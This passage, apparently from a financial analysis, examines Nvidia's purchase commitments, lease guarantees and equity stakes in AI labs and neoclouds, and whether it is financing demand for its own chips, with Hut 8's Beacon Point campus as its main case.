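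The $540bn probably leaves out the guarantees. The seven lines came to $422bn in July, and adding the $111bn increase in one of them gives $533bn. The other six would then have grown by about $7bn in total, though the change in third-party leases can't be worked out from these figures. On a consistent basis, Nvidia's commitments grew by well over 20%, rather than the 2% implied by comparing the two headline totals.

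### Whether Nvidia can afford the payments

Free cash flow is the cash a company has left after its running costs and capital spending. For the six months to July it can be worked out from Nvidia's other cash movements. Its cash and debt securities rose by $6.9bn. It also spent $46.1bn on buybacks and dividends, $35.2bn on shares in other companies after deducting sales, and $7.6bn on smaller items, mainly employees' share taxes and a payment to the chip company Groq. Against that, it raised about $25.5bn, nearly all from bonds. Free cash flow was therefore

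$6.9bn + $46.1bn + $35.2bn + $7.6bn − $25.5bn = about $70bn,

leaving out any small acquisitions. At that pace Nvidia generates $140bn a year.

The table of commitments lists $120bn due in the second half of fiscal 2027, of which $92bn is for supplies. Free cash flow is calculated after paying suppliers, so comparing it with the full $120bn would count supply costs twice and make the commitments look harder to cover than they are.

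The supply orders would strain free cash flow only to the extent that Nvidia buys more than it sells. Its cost of sales was about $29bn in the October quarter, and its forecast for the January quarter, as summarized by secwatch.observer, implies another $37bn. The half-year total of $66bn is $26bn less than the $92bn due to suppliers. Most of the difference would presumably go into inventory or advance payments. Nvidia would recover that money when it sells the products, but would have less cash for other uses until then.

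For fiscal 2028, by contrast, the July table probably understates what Nvidia will pay suppliers. It shows only $87bn of supply commitments for that year, enough for about three fiscal quarters at October's rate of sales, so Nvidia would have needed to order more just to keep sales level. Some of the $111bn of commitments it added by October is probably for fiscal 2028.

Without the supply orders, the July commitments look much easier to afford:

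| Fiscal year | Commitments other than supply | Share of $140bn |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | $19bn | 14% |
| 2029 | $19bn | 14% |
| 2030 | $18bn | 13% |
| 2031 | $12bn | 9% |

Even these shares are somewhat too high, because free cash flow is what Nvidia has left after its existing yearly spending on cloud services, rent and equipment. The equity purchases, however, are an extra claim on that cash, and $18bn of them was due by January 2027. The AI cloud agreements and third-party leases are also mostly new costs, unless customers take over the payments.

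Nvidia is also choosing to spend its cash quickly. In the first half, it spent $81bn on buybacks, dividends and net purchases of other companies' shares, which was more than its free cash flow. It sold $25bn of bonds in June. In the October quarter, it returned another $28.1bn to shareholders, according to its results announcement. Unlike rent, buybacks are optional, so Nvidia could stop them if it needed the money.

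Rent for both Beacon Point buildings is about $1.05bn in the first year, less than 1% of Nvidia's annual free cash flow at the first-half pace. By the fifteenth year it would be about $1.6bn, slightly more than 1% if free cash flow had not grown. The rent would take up a tenth of free cash flow that year only if free cash flow had fallen by almost 90%.

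## Whether Nvidia is financing demand for its own chips

Nvidia can easily afford the rent at Beacon Point, so its critics worry more about the quality of its revenue than about the cost of the lease. In circular financing, a supplier uses its money or credit to help customers buy its own products. When Nvidia does this, outsiders can't easily tell how many chips those customers would have bought without help.

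### The charge

Kathryn Harrigan, a corporate strategy specialist at Columbia Business School, thinks Nvidia's support makes underlying demand for its chips harder to assess, according to Estrada (2026) in *With Jensen Huang back as CEO*. Peddie, in *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27*, objects that Nvidia is funding its own chip customers and thinks it is turning from a technology company into a finance company. Daniel Newman, who runs the research firm Futurum Group, had already asked in November 2025 whether the demand was real, Fortune (2025) reported.

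An invented example shows why Nvidia's accounts can be misleading. Suppose Nvidia buys $1bn of new shares in an AI lab, and the lab spends the money on Nvidia's chips. At Nvidia's gross margin of about 75%, the chips cost $250m to make. Nvidia reports $1bn of revenue and $750m of gross profit, and records the shares as an asset, not an expense, but it has $250m less cash. If the lab then fails, Nvidia writes off $1bn of shares, but its real loss is the $250m it spent making the chips, or $1bn if another buyer would have paid cash for them.

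US accounting rules somewhat limit Nvidia's ability to finance demand for its own chips. A supplier that pays a customer must deduct from its revenue any amount above the fair value of what it gets in return, so Nvidia could not overpay for a customer's shares and count the excess as sales. But the fair value of a private company's shares depends heavily on what recent investors paid, and Nvidia may be one of those investors.

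Nvidia can support more chip purchases with its credit than with its cash. If it guarantees a customer's debt, a bank lends the money, the customer buys the chips, and Nvidia reports the sale without having paid anything.

According to press reports that Estrada cites, Kress had doubts of her own, and in the spring of 2026 she asked inside the company how Nvidia selected the borrowers it supported and how it valued the guarantees. She defended the arrangements in public a few months later.

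The US Securities and Exchange Commission is also investigating Nvidia's accounting, but nobody has reported that the investigation concerns customer financing. It is at an early stage, and Dina (2026) writes in *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008* that the press reports point to a change in how Nvidia breaks down its revenue by country. So far, the investigation is weak evidence for the critics.

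### The loop at Beacon Point

Before it signed the lease, Nvidia had financial ties to both companies expected to use the first building. It bought shares in Lambda in February 2025. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10bn in Anthropic, which in turn agreed to buy $30bn of computing from Microsoft's Azure cloud.

The table shows the flow of money for the first building. It includes Nvidia's earlier payments to the two companies, which were not specifically for Beacon Point.

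| Payment or promise | Amount | Whose money or credit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia buys shares in Anthropic | Up to $10bn | Nvidia's cash |
| Nvidia buys shares in Lambda | Undisclosed | Nvidia's cash |
| Nvidia rents chips back from Lambda | $1.5bn | Nvidia's cash |
| Nvidia promises Hut 8 the rent | $9.8bn | Nvidia's credit, then its cash unless a user covers the rent |
| Bondholders lend to Hut 8's project company | $4.25bn | Outside lenders |
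| Lambda raises money and buys Nvidia equipment | Perhaps $14bn to $20bn | Probably outside lenders and investors for the most part |
| Anthropic pays Lambda | $35bn | Anthropic's customers and investors, including Nvidia |

Some of Nvidia's money returns to Nvidia when Lambda buys its chips, but that money can account for only part of the purchase. Even if Anthropic spent all $10bn from Nvidia on its Lambda contract, that would cover 29% of the $35bn price. The share is probably much smaller because Anthropic has many other expenses.

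Nvidia has supported the project mainly with its credit. Its promise to pay rent persuaded bondholders to finance a building that will hold its equipment. Nvidia has probably spent very little on the site so far, and if Lambda pays the rent as expected, Nvidia may never have to spend much.

Some of Nvidia's other relationships are more circular. Nvidia owned $3.3bn of shares in the neocloud CoreWeave in late 2025, according to Fortune (2025). *엔비디아, AI 투자 '옥석 가리기'…"실제 수요·자금력 따질 것* (박, 2026) reports that Nvidia invested another $2bn in CoreWeave in January 2026, and also provided financial guarantees and promised to buy computing. Nvidia is therefore CoreWeave's supplier, shareholder, guarantor and customer. Nvidia also took a $2.1bn warrant in IREN, another neocloud, according to The Next Web.

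Nvidia's cash investments in other companies could have funded at most roughly a fifth of its total revenue in the six months to July. It spent $35.2bn on other companies' shares in that period, net of share sales, and its revenue was about $178bn. The true share must be lower, because some of those companies don't buy Nvidia's chips, and the labs also have to pay for staff and electricity.

### How Lucent and Nortel compare

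Lucent and Nortel, two of the largest makers of telecommunications equipment in the late 1990s, helped new phone and internet companies borrow money to buy their products. By September 2000, Lucent had promised customers about $8.1bn of loans and guarantees, or 24% of its annual revenue of about $34bn. Nortel had promised roughly $3bn, about a tenth of its revenue.

Many of those customers were losing money and relied on investors to stay in business. When investors stopped funding them, these customers defaulted at about the same time. Lucent had agreed to lend up to $2bn to Winstar, a young company that connected office buildings by radio. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, after Lucent refused to lend it more. A bankruptcy court later found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment it did not need so that Lucent could report more revenue, and an appeals court upheld the ruling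 in 2009.

Lucent's revenue fell to about $12bn in fiscal 2002, although spin-offs explain part of the drop. Nortel's fell by about two-thirds between 2000 and 2002. (Nortel went bankrupt in 2009, by which time it had other problems, including an accounting scandal.)

Nvidia's support for its customers is larger than Lucent's was, even relative to sales. Its commitments to neoclouds were $32bn in October, down from $36bn in July. Adding the $118bn of guarantees and July's $20bn of third-party leases brings the total to $170bn. That is about 40% of Nvidia's revenue for fiscal 2027, which will be about $424bn if the January quarter matches the company's forecast. The comparison is a little unfair to Nvidia because the total includes rent due over as long as 20 years, but the total also leaves out Nvidia's investments in labs.

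Nvidia could absorb losses much more easily than Lucent could. Lucent's operations produced hardly any cash even in 2000, while Nvidia's free cash flow is about $140bn a year. A wave of defaults would hurt Nvidia's profits and share price but would be much less likely to threaten its survival.

The more important difference is how much customers use the equipment. Much of the fiber-optic cable that phone companies laid around 2000 carried no traffic for years. Kress said in August that customers were fully using Nvidia's computing in every cloud it serves. That is Nvidia's own account, but there is no known case of it pressing a customer to take chips the customer did not need, the way Lucent pressed Winstar to take equipment.

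The comparison is strongest when applied to the risk that many customers fail at the same time. AI labs and neoclouds rely on the same investors and lenders, and the neoclouds also rely on the labs as customers. If investors lost confidence in AI, Nvidia could face claims on its guarantees while its sales were falling.

### Nvidia's defense

Kress raised the subject herself on the August earnings call, acknowledging that some people will call the arrangements circular financing but saying that Nvidia sees them differently (FactSet, *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call*, 2026). In her view, the labs have proven technology and fast-growing usage, and only a lack of computing power limits their growth.

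"We're not making loans," Kress said of the revenue-sharing deals with neoclouds. That may be literally true, but a company can take a lender's risk without lending. If customers stay away from the data center, Nvidia pays and the bank may lose nothing. Lucent's $8.1bn included guarantees because they carry the same kind of risk. Kress's reply also leaves out the nearly $50bn that Nvidia has invested in frontier labs. If a lab failed, Nvidia would be paid after the lenders.

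Nvidia also gives ordinary trade credit. Its customers were taking 60 days to pay in the July quarter, longer than before, because Nvidia had extended its terms for some large purchases. At that quarter's rate of sales, customers would have owed it about $63bn. Kress said the buyers with longer terms had investment-grade ratings, so Nvidia was not extending credit to companies that could not otherwise pay.

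She also argued that "independent capital still underwrites every deal on its own merits". Outside lenders examined the Beacon Point deal, but they were mostly judging Nvidia. They lent before anyone had reported who would use the building, so their decision is weak evidence that Lambda or Anthropic can pay. Whoever lends Lambda money for the chips will have to consider whether they can, unless Nvidia guarantees that debt too.

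The same difficulty applies to a larger plan. Nvidia has formed partnerships with six financial firms, including Apollo, BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, to raise more than $500bn from outside investors for the labs' infrastructure. If those investors bore the first losses, that would be good evidence of independent confidence in the labs, but Kress did not say on the call who would bear them.

Nvidia's third argument is that its risk is limited because other customers could use the chips. This is convincing if one lab fails because another has overtaken it, since the more successful lab would want the chips. In a general slump, the argument is much less convincing, because many companies would be giving up chips at once, and those chips would compete with Nvidia's new ones.

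Even in good times, Nvidia's new chips make its old ones less valuable. Kress called the platform "durable", but said on the same call that Vera Rubin systems do 30 times as much work per megawatt as Grace Blackwell Ultra, the previous generation. If a later generation did only three times as much work per megawatt, the operator of a site with a fixed power supply could triple its output by replacing its machines, and might have little use for the old ones. The old machines would still be worth running wherever power was plentiful or chips were scarce. The building and its grid connection should hold their value better than the chips, which makes Nvidia's lease a safer form of support than a guarantee on the chips.

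Kress said that the labs Nvidia supports with its balance sheet would account for roughly a quarter of its business in fiscal 2028. The rest would come from investment-grade customers "or those that are backed by one". *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Nvidia now expects revenue to grow by 75% that year. That implies about $740bn of revenue, so a quarter would be about $185bn. That amount is hard to call marginal, since it exceeds Nvidia's entire revenue in the first half of fiscal 2027.

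The quarter may overstate or understate financed demand. Some of what those labs buy needs no help from Nvidia. For example, OpenAI's existing and planned commitments cover about 12 GW of Nvidia computing, while the Ohio guarantee covers 4.25 GW. On the other hand, a cloud company that buys chips to serve a lab, as with Anthropic's $30bn Azure contract, probably counts as an investment-grade customer even though its order depends on the lab's ability to pay. "Backed by one" could also include companies backed by Nvidia, which is itself investment grade.

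### Why support customers during a shortage?

Nvidia expects its chips to remain scarce until at least the end of fiscal 2028. If they do, it is not obvious why the company needs to help anyone buy them.

Nvidia's forecasts allow a rough test. In August, Kress said customers' forecasts pointed to growth of about 100% in fiscal 2028, but supply would allow only 70%. If demand has not changed since then and supply now allows 75%, the orders that Nvidia cannot fill are worth

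$424bn × (2.00 − 1.75) = about $106bn.

The supported labs are expected to buy about $185bn. If they bought nothing, the unfilled orders would replace $106bn of that, and Nvidia would miss its forecast by about $79bn, though its revenue would still grow by 56%. The labs would have to cut their orders by about 57% before Nvidia had any chips left over.

Without Nvidia's support for labs, every chip would still sell in a wide range of cases, though not all. Labs that lost that support would presumably buy fewer chips rather than none. This suggests that the support has little effect on how many chips Nvidia sells in fiscal 2028.

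The demand figure is the weak point in this calculation. Buyers who expect a shortage often order more than they need, then cancel the excess once supply improves. Customers' forecasts may also assume that Nvidia's support will continue. If demand really grew by 85% instead of 100%, the unfilled orders would be worth only $42bn, and a 23% cut by the supported labs would be enough to leave chips unsold.

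Extra buyers could also raise the price of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia had been raising prices by about 15% to pass on the higher cost of memory, according to Bill Birmingham of the investment firm Rex Financial (Gerut, 2026, *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*). Customers accept such increases more readily when others are waiting to buy. On $740bn of sales, each 1% increase in price brings Nvidia more than $7bn a year. Financed demand could therefore raise Nvidia's revenue even in a year when it cannot make more chips.

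During the shortage, though, the support mostly influences who gets the chips. It also helps Nvidia compete with Google for the labs' business. Google had guaranteed $44bn of lease payments on other companies' data centers by July, up from $6.5bn nine months earlier, according to The Next Web. Without Nvidia's support, a lab might well build just as much capacity but fill more of it with Google's chips.

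Anthropic may be such a case. Nvidia announced its investment in Anthropic in November 2025, and Huang described the company as being on Nvidia's platform for the first time, according to VectorShift's summary of that month's earnings call. Anthropic was already a large user of computing, so the investment may have helped Nvidia win a customer from its rivals, which adds less to total demand for AI chips than a new buyer would.

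About $115bn of the $170bn in support is for the first phase in Ohio and the second Beacon Point building, both due in fiscal 2029. None of that support can help Nvidia sell chips for use in those buildings before the forecast shortage is due to end.

This favors the explanation that Nvidia is securing sites early. It also means the critics' case could grow stronger. If chips are plentiful in 2029, a customer that can buy only with Nvidia's credit will add to Nvidia's sales, which it probably does not do today.

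### Whether Anthropic's customers can pay

The loop is much less worrying if the last company in the chain earns enough from its own customers. Before listing its shares in November, Anthropic reported revenue of $17bn for the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4bn a year earlier, and an operating loss of $567m, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

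Revenue from customers therefore covered about 97% of Anthropic's operating costs for the quarter, including computing. The net loss was far larger, at $23.3bn, but most of it was an accounting charge on convertible notes, not money spent running the business.

At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic's sales come to $68bn a year. The Lambda contract averages $5.8bn a year, less than 9% of that, so Anthropic could pay for the computing at Beacon Point from its current sales. Nvidia's $10bn investment equals less than two months of those sales.

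The problem is Anthropic's other commitments. The same filing lists about $895bn of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter pace. Spread evenly over ten years, the payments would be about $90bn a year, a third more than Anthropic's annual revenue at that pace. Forlini reported a much lower figure of $567bn for planned spending on computing, so the two totals evidently cover different things.

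Anthropic would need about $149bn in annual revenue, 2.2 times its third-quarter pace, to keep those payments at or below 60% of revenue. Its revenue grew by about 47% in that quarter, and two more quarters of the same growth would be almost enough. But revenue had grown by about 144% the quarter before, so growth is slowing quickly. Whether Anthropic could meet the payments also depends on when they fall due, because a large bill would be much harder to pay in 2027 than in 2032.

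Anthropic has a financial cushion for the next few years. Investors bought about $81bn of its shares in the listing, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), and most of that money presumably went to the company. The sum is far larger than Nvidia's investment, and most of the investors don't sell chips.

Some of Anthropic's revenue may come from companies that are spending investors' money. Kress said that venture capital funding for AI exceeded $400bn in the first half of 2026 and that companies spend about 70% of such funding, or some $280bn, on computing. She offered this as evidence of demand, and it does show that money from outside Nvidia is paying for a lot of computing. But when a startup pays Anthropic out of its latest funding round, that doesn't yet prove anyone will pay for the startup's own product. Birmingham had a similar concern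 about the price increases, because the return customers get from AI was still unknown.

In the six months covered by the venture figure, investors put more than eight times as much into AI companies as Nvidia has put into frontier labs in total. The venture figure may include some of Nvidia's money, and much of the investment probably went to the same labs. If demand for AI computing turns out to be inflated, other investors will have provided most of the cash behind it, and Nvidia's guarantees will have helped lenders add more.

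Nvidia's guarantees include $105bn for OpenAI's leases in Ohio. Applying the same test to OpenAI would require its own revenue, costs and commitments, not Anthropic's. The result would matter more to Nvidia, because the Ohio guarantee is more than ten times the base rent on the building Anthropic is expected to use.

### Telling financed demand from independent demand

Nvidia could settle much of the argument by publishing its sales to companies in which it owns shares or whose obligations it supports. It currently divides data center revenue between large cloud companies and everyone else, and neither figure is a good substitute for those sales. The first includes chips bought to serve the labs, and the second combines neoclouds with manufacturers, governments and other buyers that may not need financial support.

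Kress had predicted that growth in the October quarter would come mainly from customers other than large cloud companies. Instead, sales to large cloud companies rose from $49bn to $60.1bn, while sales to everyone else rose from $40bn to $47.5bn, based on the October figures from secwatch.observer. Large cloud companies, which can generally borrow without Nvidia's help, therefore accounted for about 60% of the total increase.

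Nvidia had also paused its revenue-sharing scheme for neoclouds in late August. If neoclouds had depended heavily on new deals of this kind, sales to the second group would eventually fall sharply. Those sales grew by 19% in the first quarter after the pause, which is mildly reassuring, though most of those customers had probably ordered their chips and arranged financing months earlier. Several more quarters of growth without the scheme would be much better evidence.

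The fall in Nvidia's neocloud commitments from $36bn to $32bn is harder to interpret. Other customers may have taken capacity that Nvidia had promised to buy, which would be a good sign. But the drop could also reflect projects that had problems, because the commitments take effect only once a neocloud has financed its equipment and its data center is running, and 박 reports that Nvidia can reduce or cancel some of them. Nvidia would clear this up by reporting how much it has paid for capacity that nobody else wanted.

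Kress said in November that Nvidia would be "disciplined and selective" in its support. She was also interim chief executive at the time, between Huang's resignation on 12 November and his return on the 23rd, so the policy may not last. If Nvidia did become stricter, the customers it turned away would be a useful test of whether its financing had been sustaining demand for its chips. Those with strong demand should be able to borrow elsewhere, perhaps at a higher price, and keep buying.

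At Beacon Point, the first sign will be how Lambda pays for the chips. If lenders accept Anthropic's contract as security without a guarantee from Nvidia, they would be making the independent judgment that Kress described. The second building may be a clearer test because it has no known user. Nvidia will only have reserved the site if a company in which it owns no shares takes the building at full rent and finances its own equipment. But if Nvidia first has to invest in the user or charge it less rent than Nvidia pays Hut 8, it will be paying for part of its own sale.

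## How analysts and investors judge the risk

Nvidia's lease on the first Beacon Point building lasts 15 years, but Anthropic, the building's expected user, has reportedly signed a contract with Lambda for only six. Rent on the lease totals about $3.4bn over the first six years. About $6.4bn will still be owed when Anthropic's contract ends, and Nvidia will have to pay it unless another company has taken on the rest of the lease.

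Nvidia could easily absorb that loss. Its adjusted profit for the October quarter was $2.68 a share, according to Wheatley, which comes to roughly $65bn. The remaining rent is about a tenth of that and is due over nine years.

### What an empty building would cost

By the seventh year, the 3% annual increases will have raised the rent on one building from $527m to $629m. A new user would pay the market rate at the time, and Nvidia would have to cover any shortfall.

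| From the seventh year | Nvidia's loss on one building over nine years |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes the building | $6.4bn |
| It is empty for a year, then lets at half Nvidia's rent | $3.5bn |
| It lets immediately at half Nvidia's rent | $3.2bn |
| It lets immediately at the 2026 starting rent, rising 3% a year | $1.0bn |

(The figures assume that Lambda covers the full rent for six years and nothing afterward. They leave out property tax, insurance and maintenance, which Nvidia would also owe on an empty building.)

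The last row shows that Nvidia could lose money even if rents for new leases stayed at their 2026 level, because its own rent rises every year.

The half-rent cases are less likely than they look. Rent is only about a tenth of what Anthropic reportedly pays for computing, so halving it would lower a user's total cost by about 5%, too little to attract a company that doesn't need the computers. Nvidia would probably have to accept half rent only if many similar buildings were empty at the same time, and its losses at Beacon Point would then be small compared with its other problems.

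### Losses that arrive together

A fall in AI spending would reduce Nvidia's chip sales and the value of its shares in AI labs and neoclouds. It would also make those companies more likely to default on leases that Nvidia guarantees, and leave Nvidia paying for cloud capacity nobody else wanted. These outcomes are likely to happen in the same year, which analysts would miss if they added up the expected loss on each commitment separately.

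Under the Ohio guarantee, the amount Nvidia owes if OpenAI defaults depends on how much the landlord can still get for the site. Nvidia might owe nothing while data centers are scarce, but it could owe most of the guaranteed minimum in a slump. INDmoney, an Indian investment platform, reports that OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia for anything it pays. However, Nvidia would be collecting from a company that had just defaulted.

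The table below shows a hypothetical bad year around 2030, using the latest known size of each commitment. The percentages are illustrative, not forecasts.

| What goes wrong | Cost to Nvidia |
|---|---|
| Sales run a third below October's pace | $116bn of gross profit |
| A tenth of the $390bn of supplies on order is useless | $39bn |
| Half of the nearly $50bn invested in frontier labs is lost | $25bn |
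| Nvidia has to pay a fifth of its $118bn of guarantees | $24bn |
| Nobody else wants half of a year's guaranteed cloud capacity | $4bn |
| Both Beacon Point buildings are empty all year | $1bn |
| Total | $209bn |

Lost chip sales account for more than half of the total, and Beacon Point for about 0.5%. At October's pace, Nvidia earns an adjusted profit of about $260bn a year after tax, so it would still make money. If sales fell by two-thirds, as Nortel's did after 2000, the total would be about $325bn, roughly enough to wipe out the year's profit. Nvidia could cut costs and stop its buybacks, but it might also have to borrow when lenders had become nervous about AI.

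### What analysts say about Beacon Point

Most analysts who have written about Beacon Point cover Hut 8, so they judge the lease from the landlord's side. Mark Palmer of Benchmark Equity Research, the most enthusiastic of them, raised his target for Hut 8's share price from $85 to $165 in mid-July, according to The Block's *Benchmark sees ‘long pathway for growth’ in Hut 8* (2026). Eight days later, after the second lease, he raised it again, to $195.

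Palmer argues that Hut 8 works in the right order, securing power first, then finding a tenant, and only then financing construction. He also stressed how quickly it had leased the campus, before the site had electricity. He now compares Hut 8 to a real estate investment trust (a company that owns property and pays most of its income to shareholders) with a development business attached, according to The Block's *Benchmark sees Hut 8 becoming a 'power-first data center REIT'* (2026).

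Leasing a campus before it has power reduces Hut 8's risk of building something nobody wants, but the company must still deliver the campus. A trust that owns finished buildings does not have that problem. Briefing.com's *Hut 8 Powers Higher After Fully Commercializing Beacon Point with Second Lease* (2026) supports the deal but says the income will likely depend on completing both phases on schedule.

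Palmer's target is also well above the July price target of $135 in TIKR's *Hut 8 Stock Pops 10%*. Analysts disagree about how much Hut 8 is worth, but at the start of September all 18 covering the company recommended buying the shares, according to CFi.CN's *Hut 8 AI转型故事获Nvidia背书 分析师喊涨143%* (2026). This agreement is not very reassuring, since it means none of them was publicly making the case against the company.

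No analyst is known to have estimated what Beacon Point could cost Nvidia, which is understandable because the $19.6bn of rent equals about 0.4% of Nvidia's June market value.

### What analysts say about Nvidia's commitments

Analysts who cover Nvidia look at the commitments as a whole. On the August earnings call, Vivek Arya of Bank of America said that everything in the company's disclosures added up to about $500bn. He asked whether more investments were coming and how much cash Nvidia would need in fiscal 2028.

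Arya got only part of an answer. Huang responded to his separate question about labs designing their own chips, and said his only regret about investing in the labs was that he "didn't invest more and sooner". According to FactSet's transcript, Kress pointed out that much of the $500bn was for supplies Nvidia needs to build products it expects to sell over the next few years. That is a fair objection to treating the total as money put at risk for customers. But neither executive ruled out further commitments or gave a cash figure.

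Nvidia's disclosures show that, as of July, $19bn of its commitments was due in fiscal 2028, excluding supplies. By October, both its supply orders and its guarantees had grown again.

Credit analysts were fairly relaxed about Nvidia's bond sale in June. Robert Schiffman of Bloomberg Intelligence thought cheap long-term debt would help pay for Nvidia's AI investments without threatening its AA rating, according to *Nvidia raises over €21.5bn in first bond sale since 2021* (Mealha, 2026). Andy Li of the research firm CreditSights was not surprised that Nvidia skipped the usual investor calls before the sale, given its dominant market and financial position.

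Both commented before Nvidia disclosed the third-party leases and the Ohio guarantee. *Nvidia joins AI borrowing frenzy with $25 million bond sale* (2026; the headline should say "billion") reported that analysts at the time also expected Nvidia to generate more than $200bn of free cash flow in fiscal 2027. Nvidia generated about $70bn in the first half. To meet that forecast, it would need almost twice as much in the second half, when large payments to suppliers are also due.

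The more worried commentators focus on what would happen in a downturn. Vested Finance's *Does Nvidia actually have $200 billion of debt?* counts about $170bn of guarantees and backstops that are off Nvidia's balance sheet now but would move onto it in a downturn. One is Nvidia's $6.3bn promise, made in September 2025, to buy capacity that CoreWeave cannot rent out. The article rejects the idea that Nvidia is hiding a large debt and calls the practice "balance-sheet-as-a-service", meaning that Nvidia uses its financial strength to back its customers.

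That is a good description of Beacon Point, though a downturn would not turn all $170bn into debt.

### What the rating agencies look at

Moody's had warned about data center leases before Nvidia signed at Beacon Point. *Moody's flags $662 billion risk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the agency counted $662bn of leases that had not yet begun at the five largest US hyperscalers. Nvidia, which was not one of the five, had $45bn of future leases in July, about 7% as much.

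The Moody's Ratings report, *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026), is mainly about two gaps in the accounting rules. A tenant can leave out optional renewal periods, and it can also leave out a promise to compensate the landlord at the end of the lease unless it will probably have to pay. A company can therefore sign a short lease, promise to compensate the landlord if it leaves, and report much less than it may eventually owe. According to IFR, a news service covering capital markets, Moody's called the disclosures "opaque" and said it was ready to adjust the companies' debt in its own analysis.

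Beacon Point has less of this problem because the lease's base term is 15 years and there is no sign that Nvidia would owe Hut 8 anything for declining to extend. The Ohio guarantee is much closer to what worried Moody's.

*AI Credit*, by the rating agency KBRA, covers Nvidia and six other large companies. It argues that, beyond capital spending and ordinary debt, off-balance-sheet commitments are an increasingly important part of their credit risk. Nvidia fits that argument well, since four of the other companies account for about 89% of the group's capital spending, leaving about 11% for Nvidia and the remaining two. KBRA (2026) announced the research on 26 August, the day Nvidia published its July figures, so the research probably could not account for the new third-party leases.

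S&P Global Ratings was more positive in June, when it raised Nvidia's rating from AA− to AA. Asianet Newsable's *AI Boom To Drive NVDA Higher?* (2026) reports that S&P expected revenue of $544bn and free operating cash flow of $276bn in fiscal 2028. Nvidia's latest forecast implies about $740bn of revenue that year, more than a third higher. But S&P also warned that AI spending depends on customers being able to raise money from investors and lenders, a risk that applies to all the commitments.

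In November the agencies became more cautious, but not because of the leases. Moody's lowered its outlook for Nvidia to stable and kept the rating at Aa1, one step above S&P's, according to Dobler's *Moody's senkt Nvidias Rating-Ausblick auf stabil* (2026). S&P then put its rating on "CreditWatch negative", which means it may downgrade Nvidia within 90 days. International Business Times' *Nvidia Makes A Record $115.8 Billion In Revenue* (2026) attributes the move to concerns about governance.

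S&P was specifically concerned that board members "may have compromised their independence" (Morales, 2026, in *Credit rating agency puts Nvidia on notice for possible downgrade*). On 17 November, chairman Harvey Jones told analysts that the board had no intention of bringing Huang back. Six days later, the board voted unanimously to reinstate him, after President Trump publicly called for his return and senior US officials gave their views (Orton, 2026, in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). The German report *Nvidia droht Rating-Herabstufung durch S&P Global Ratings* (2026) stresses that S&P had no complaint about the business itself.

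Governance and the commitments are partly connected, though, because directors need to be willing to question a $105bn guarantee, especially when the chief executive regrets not having invested more.

A one-step downgrade of Nvidia would matter little at Beacon Point. It would return the company to AA−, the S&P rating it held when Hut 8 sold the bonds for the first building. Moody's rated those bonds Baa2 and still rates Nvidia far higher.

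### What bond investors charged

Nvidia's $25bn bond sale on 15 June was its first since 2021. Azhar, Bautzer and Kachwala report in *Nvidia to raise $25 billion in first corporate bond sale* that the company had planned to raise about $20bn, but orders reached $85bn. The bonds came in seven parts, with maturities from two to 30 years. Strong demand let Nvidia cut the yield on the longest part from 0.90 percentage points above US government bonds to 0.65.

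Eleven days earlier, investors had charged Hut 8's project company 1.65 percentage points more than government bonds yielded. The extra percentage point compared with Nvidia's bonds is a rough measure of what they wanted for relying on an unfinished building instead of on Nvidia directly. It is rough because the two sets of bonds have different maturities and because credit markets had improved by the time Nvidia sold its bonds. News of a framework deal between the US and Iran had pushed investment-grade companies' borrowing costs, relative to government bonds, to their lowest since early February.

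Weiss Ratings' *Why Nvidia Is Becoming the Bank Behind the AI Boom* finds the same reliance on strong backers across the market. It reports that lenders charge about 2.25 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight loans, on projects with contracted income and a backstop. That is far less than they would charge based on the operators' credit alone. The lenders are therefore trusting mostly in the backers, and their confidence would weaken across the market if they came to doubt a backer as widely used as Nvidia.

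The cost of insuring Nvidia's bonds against default rose to a record on 27 July, a hint of such doubt. The Next Web's *Nvidia announced $750bn of AI deals. Its own credit market flinched* reports that the price of a five-year credit default swap, the contract that provides this insurance, reached 0.82% a year, or $82,000 annually for $10m of bonds. If bondholders recovered 40% after a default, a common assumption, that price would correspond to a default risk of about 1.4% a year.

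The real risk is almost certainly lower, because insurance sellers also want a profit and the contract had been actively traded only since November 2025. The rise came a day before the Financial Times named Nvidia as Hut 8's tenant, so Beacon Point can't have caused it unless the news had leaked. The likely trigger was a Bloomberg report that Nvidia was working on AI infrastructure deals worth more than $750bn. Investors seemed much more concerned about how many such deals Nvidia might sign than about any one of them.

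### How the shares moved

Beacon Point is too small for investors' views of it to show in Nvidia's share price. At Nvidia's June market value of about $5.14tn, a 1% move is worth $51bn, more than twice the 15 years' rent on both buildings. Hut 8's share price is a better guide, although it also responds to the price of bitcoin and to the company's other projects.

| Date in 2026 | News | Share move | What else happened |
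|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | First Beacon Point lease | Hut 8 up 37% | Hut 8's quarterly revenue missed forecasts |
| 15 June | Nvidia's bond sale | Nvidia up 3.5% | The US-Iran deal steadied credit markets |
| 20 July | Second Beacon Point lease | Hut 8 up 10% to 14% | No other major company news known |
| 26 August | Nvidia's July-quarter results | Nvidia down more than 2% at first | Nvidia forecast 70% growth but lower margins |
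| 1 September | Reports of the Anthropic deal | Hut 8 up as much as 4% before the market opened | The reports again named Nvidia as tenant |
| 17 November | Nvidia's October-quarter results | Nvidia up more than 4% in late trading | Nvidia raised its forecast after a week of falling shares |
| 1 December | Hut 8's lease with an AI developer | Hut 8 up 12% | Hut 8 agreed to buy rights to mining sites |

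Hut 8's shares rose far more on the first lease than on the second, although the rent was the same. Parameter reports that they rose 37% in May, when investors learned that a highly rated company would rent half the campus. By the second lease, in July, investors could reasonably expect a tenant for the other half. TIKR reports a 10% rise that day and The Energy Mag's *Hut 8 Jumps 14% on $9.8 Billion Lease* reports 14%, probably because they used prices from different times.

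Neither company's shares are known to have moved clearly after the Financial Times report on 28 July. Hut 8's investors already knew that the tenant had excellent credit, so learning its name did little to change the rent they could expect.

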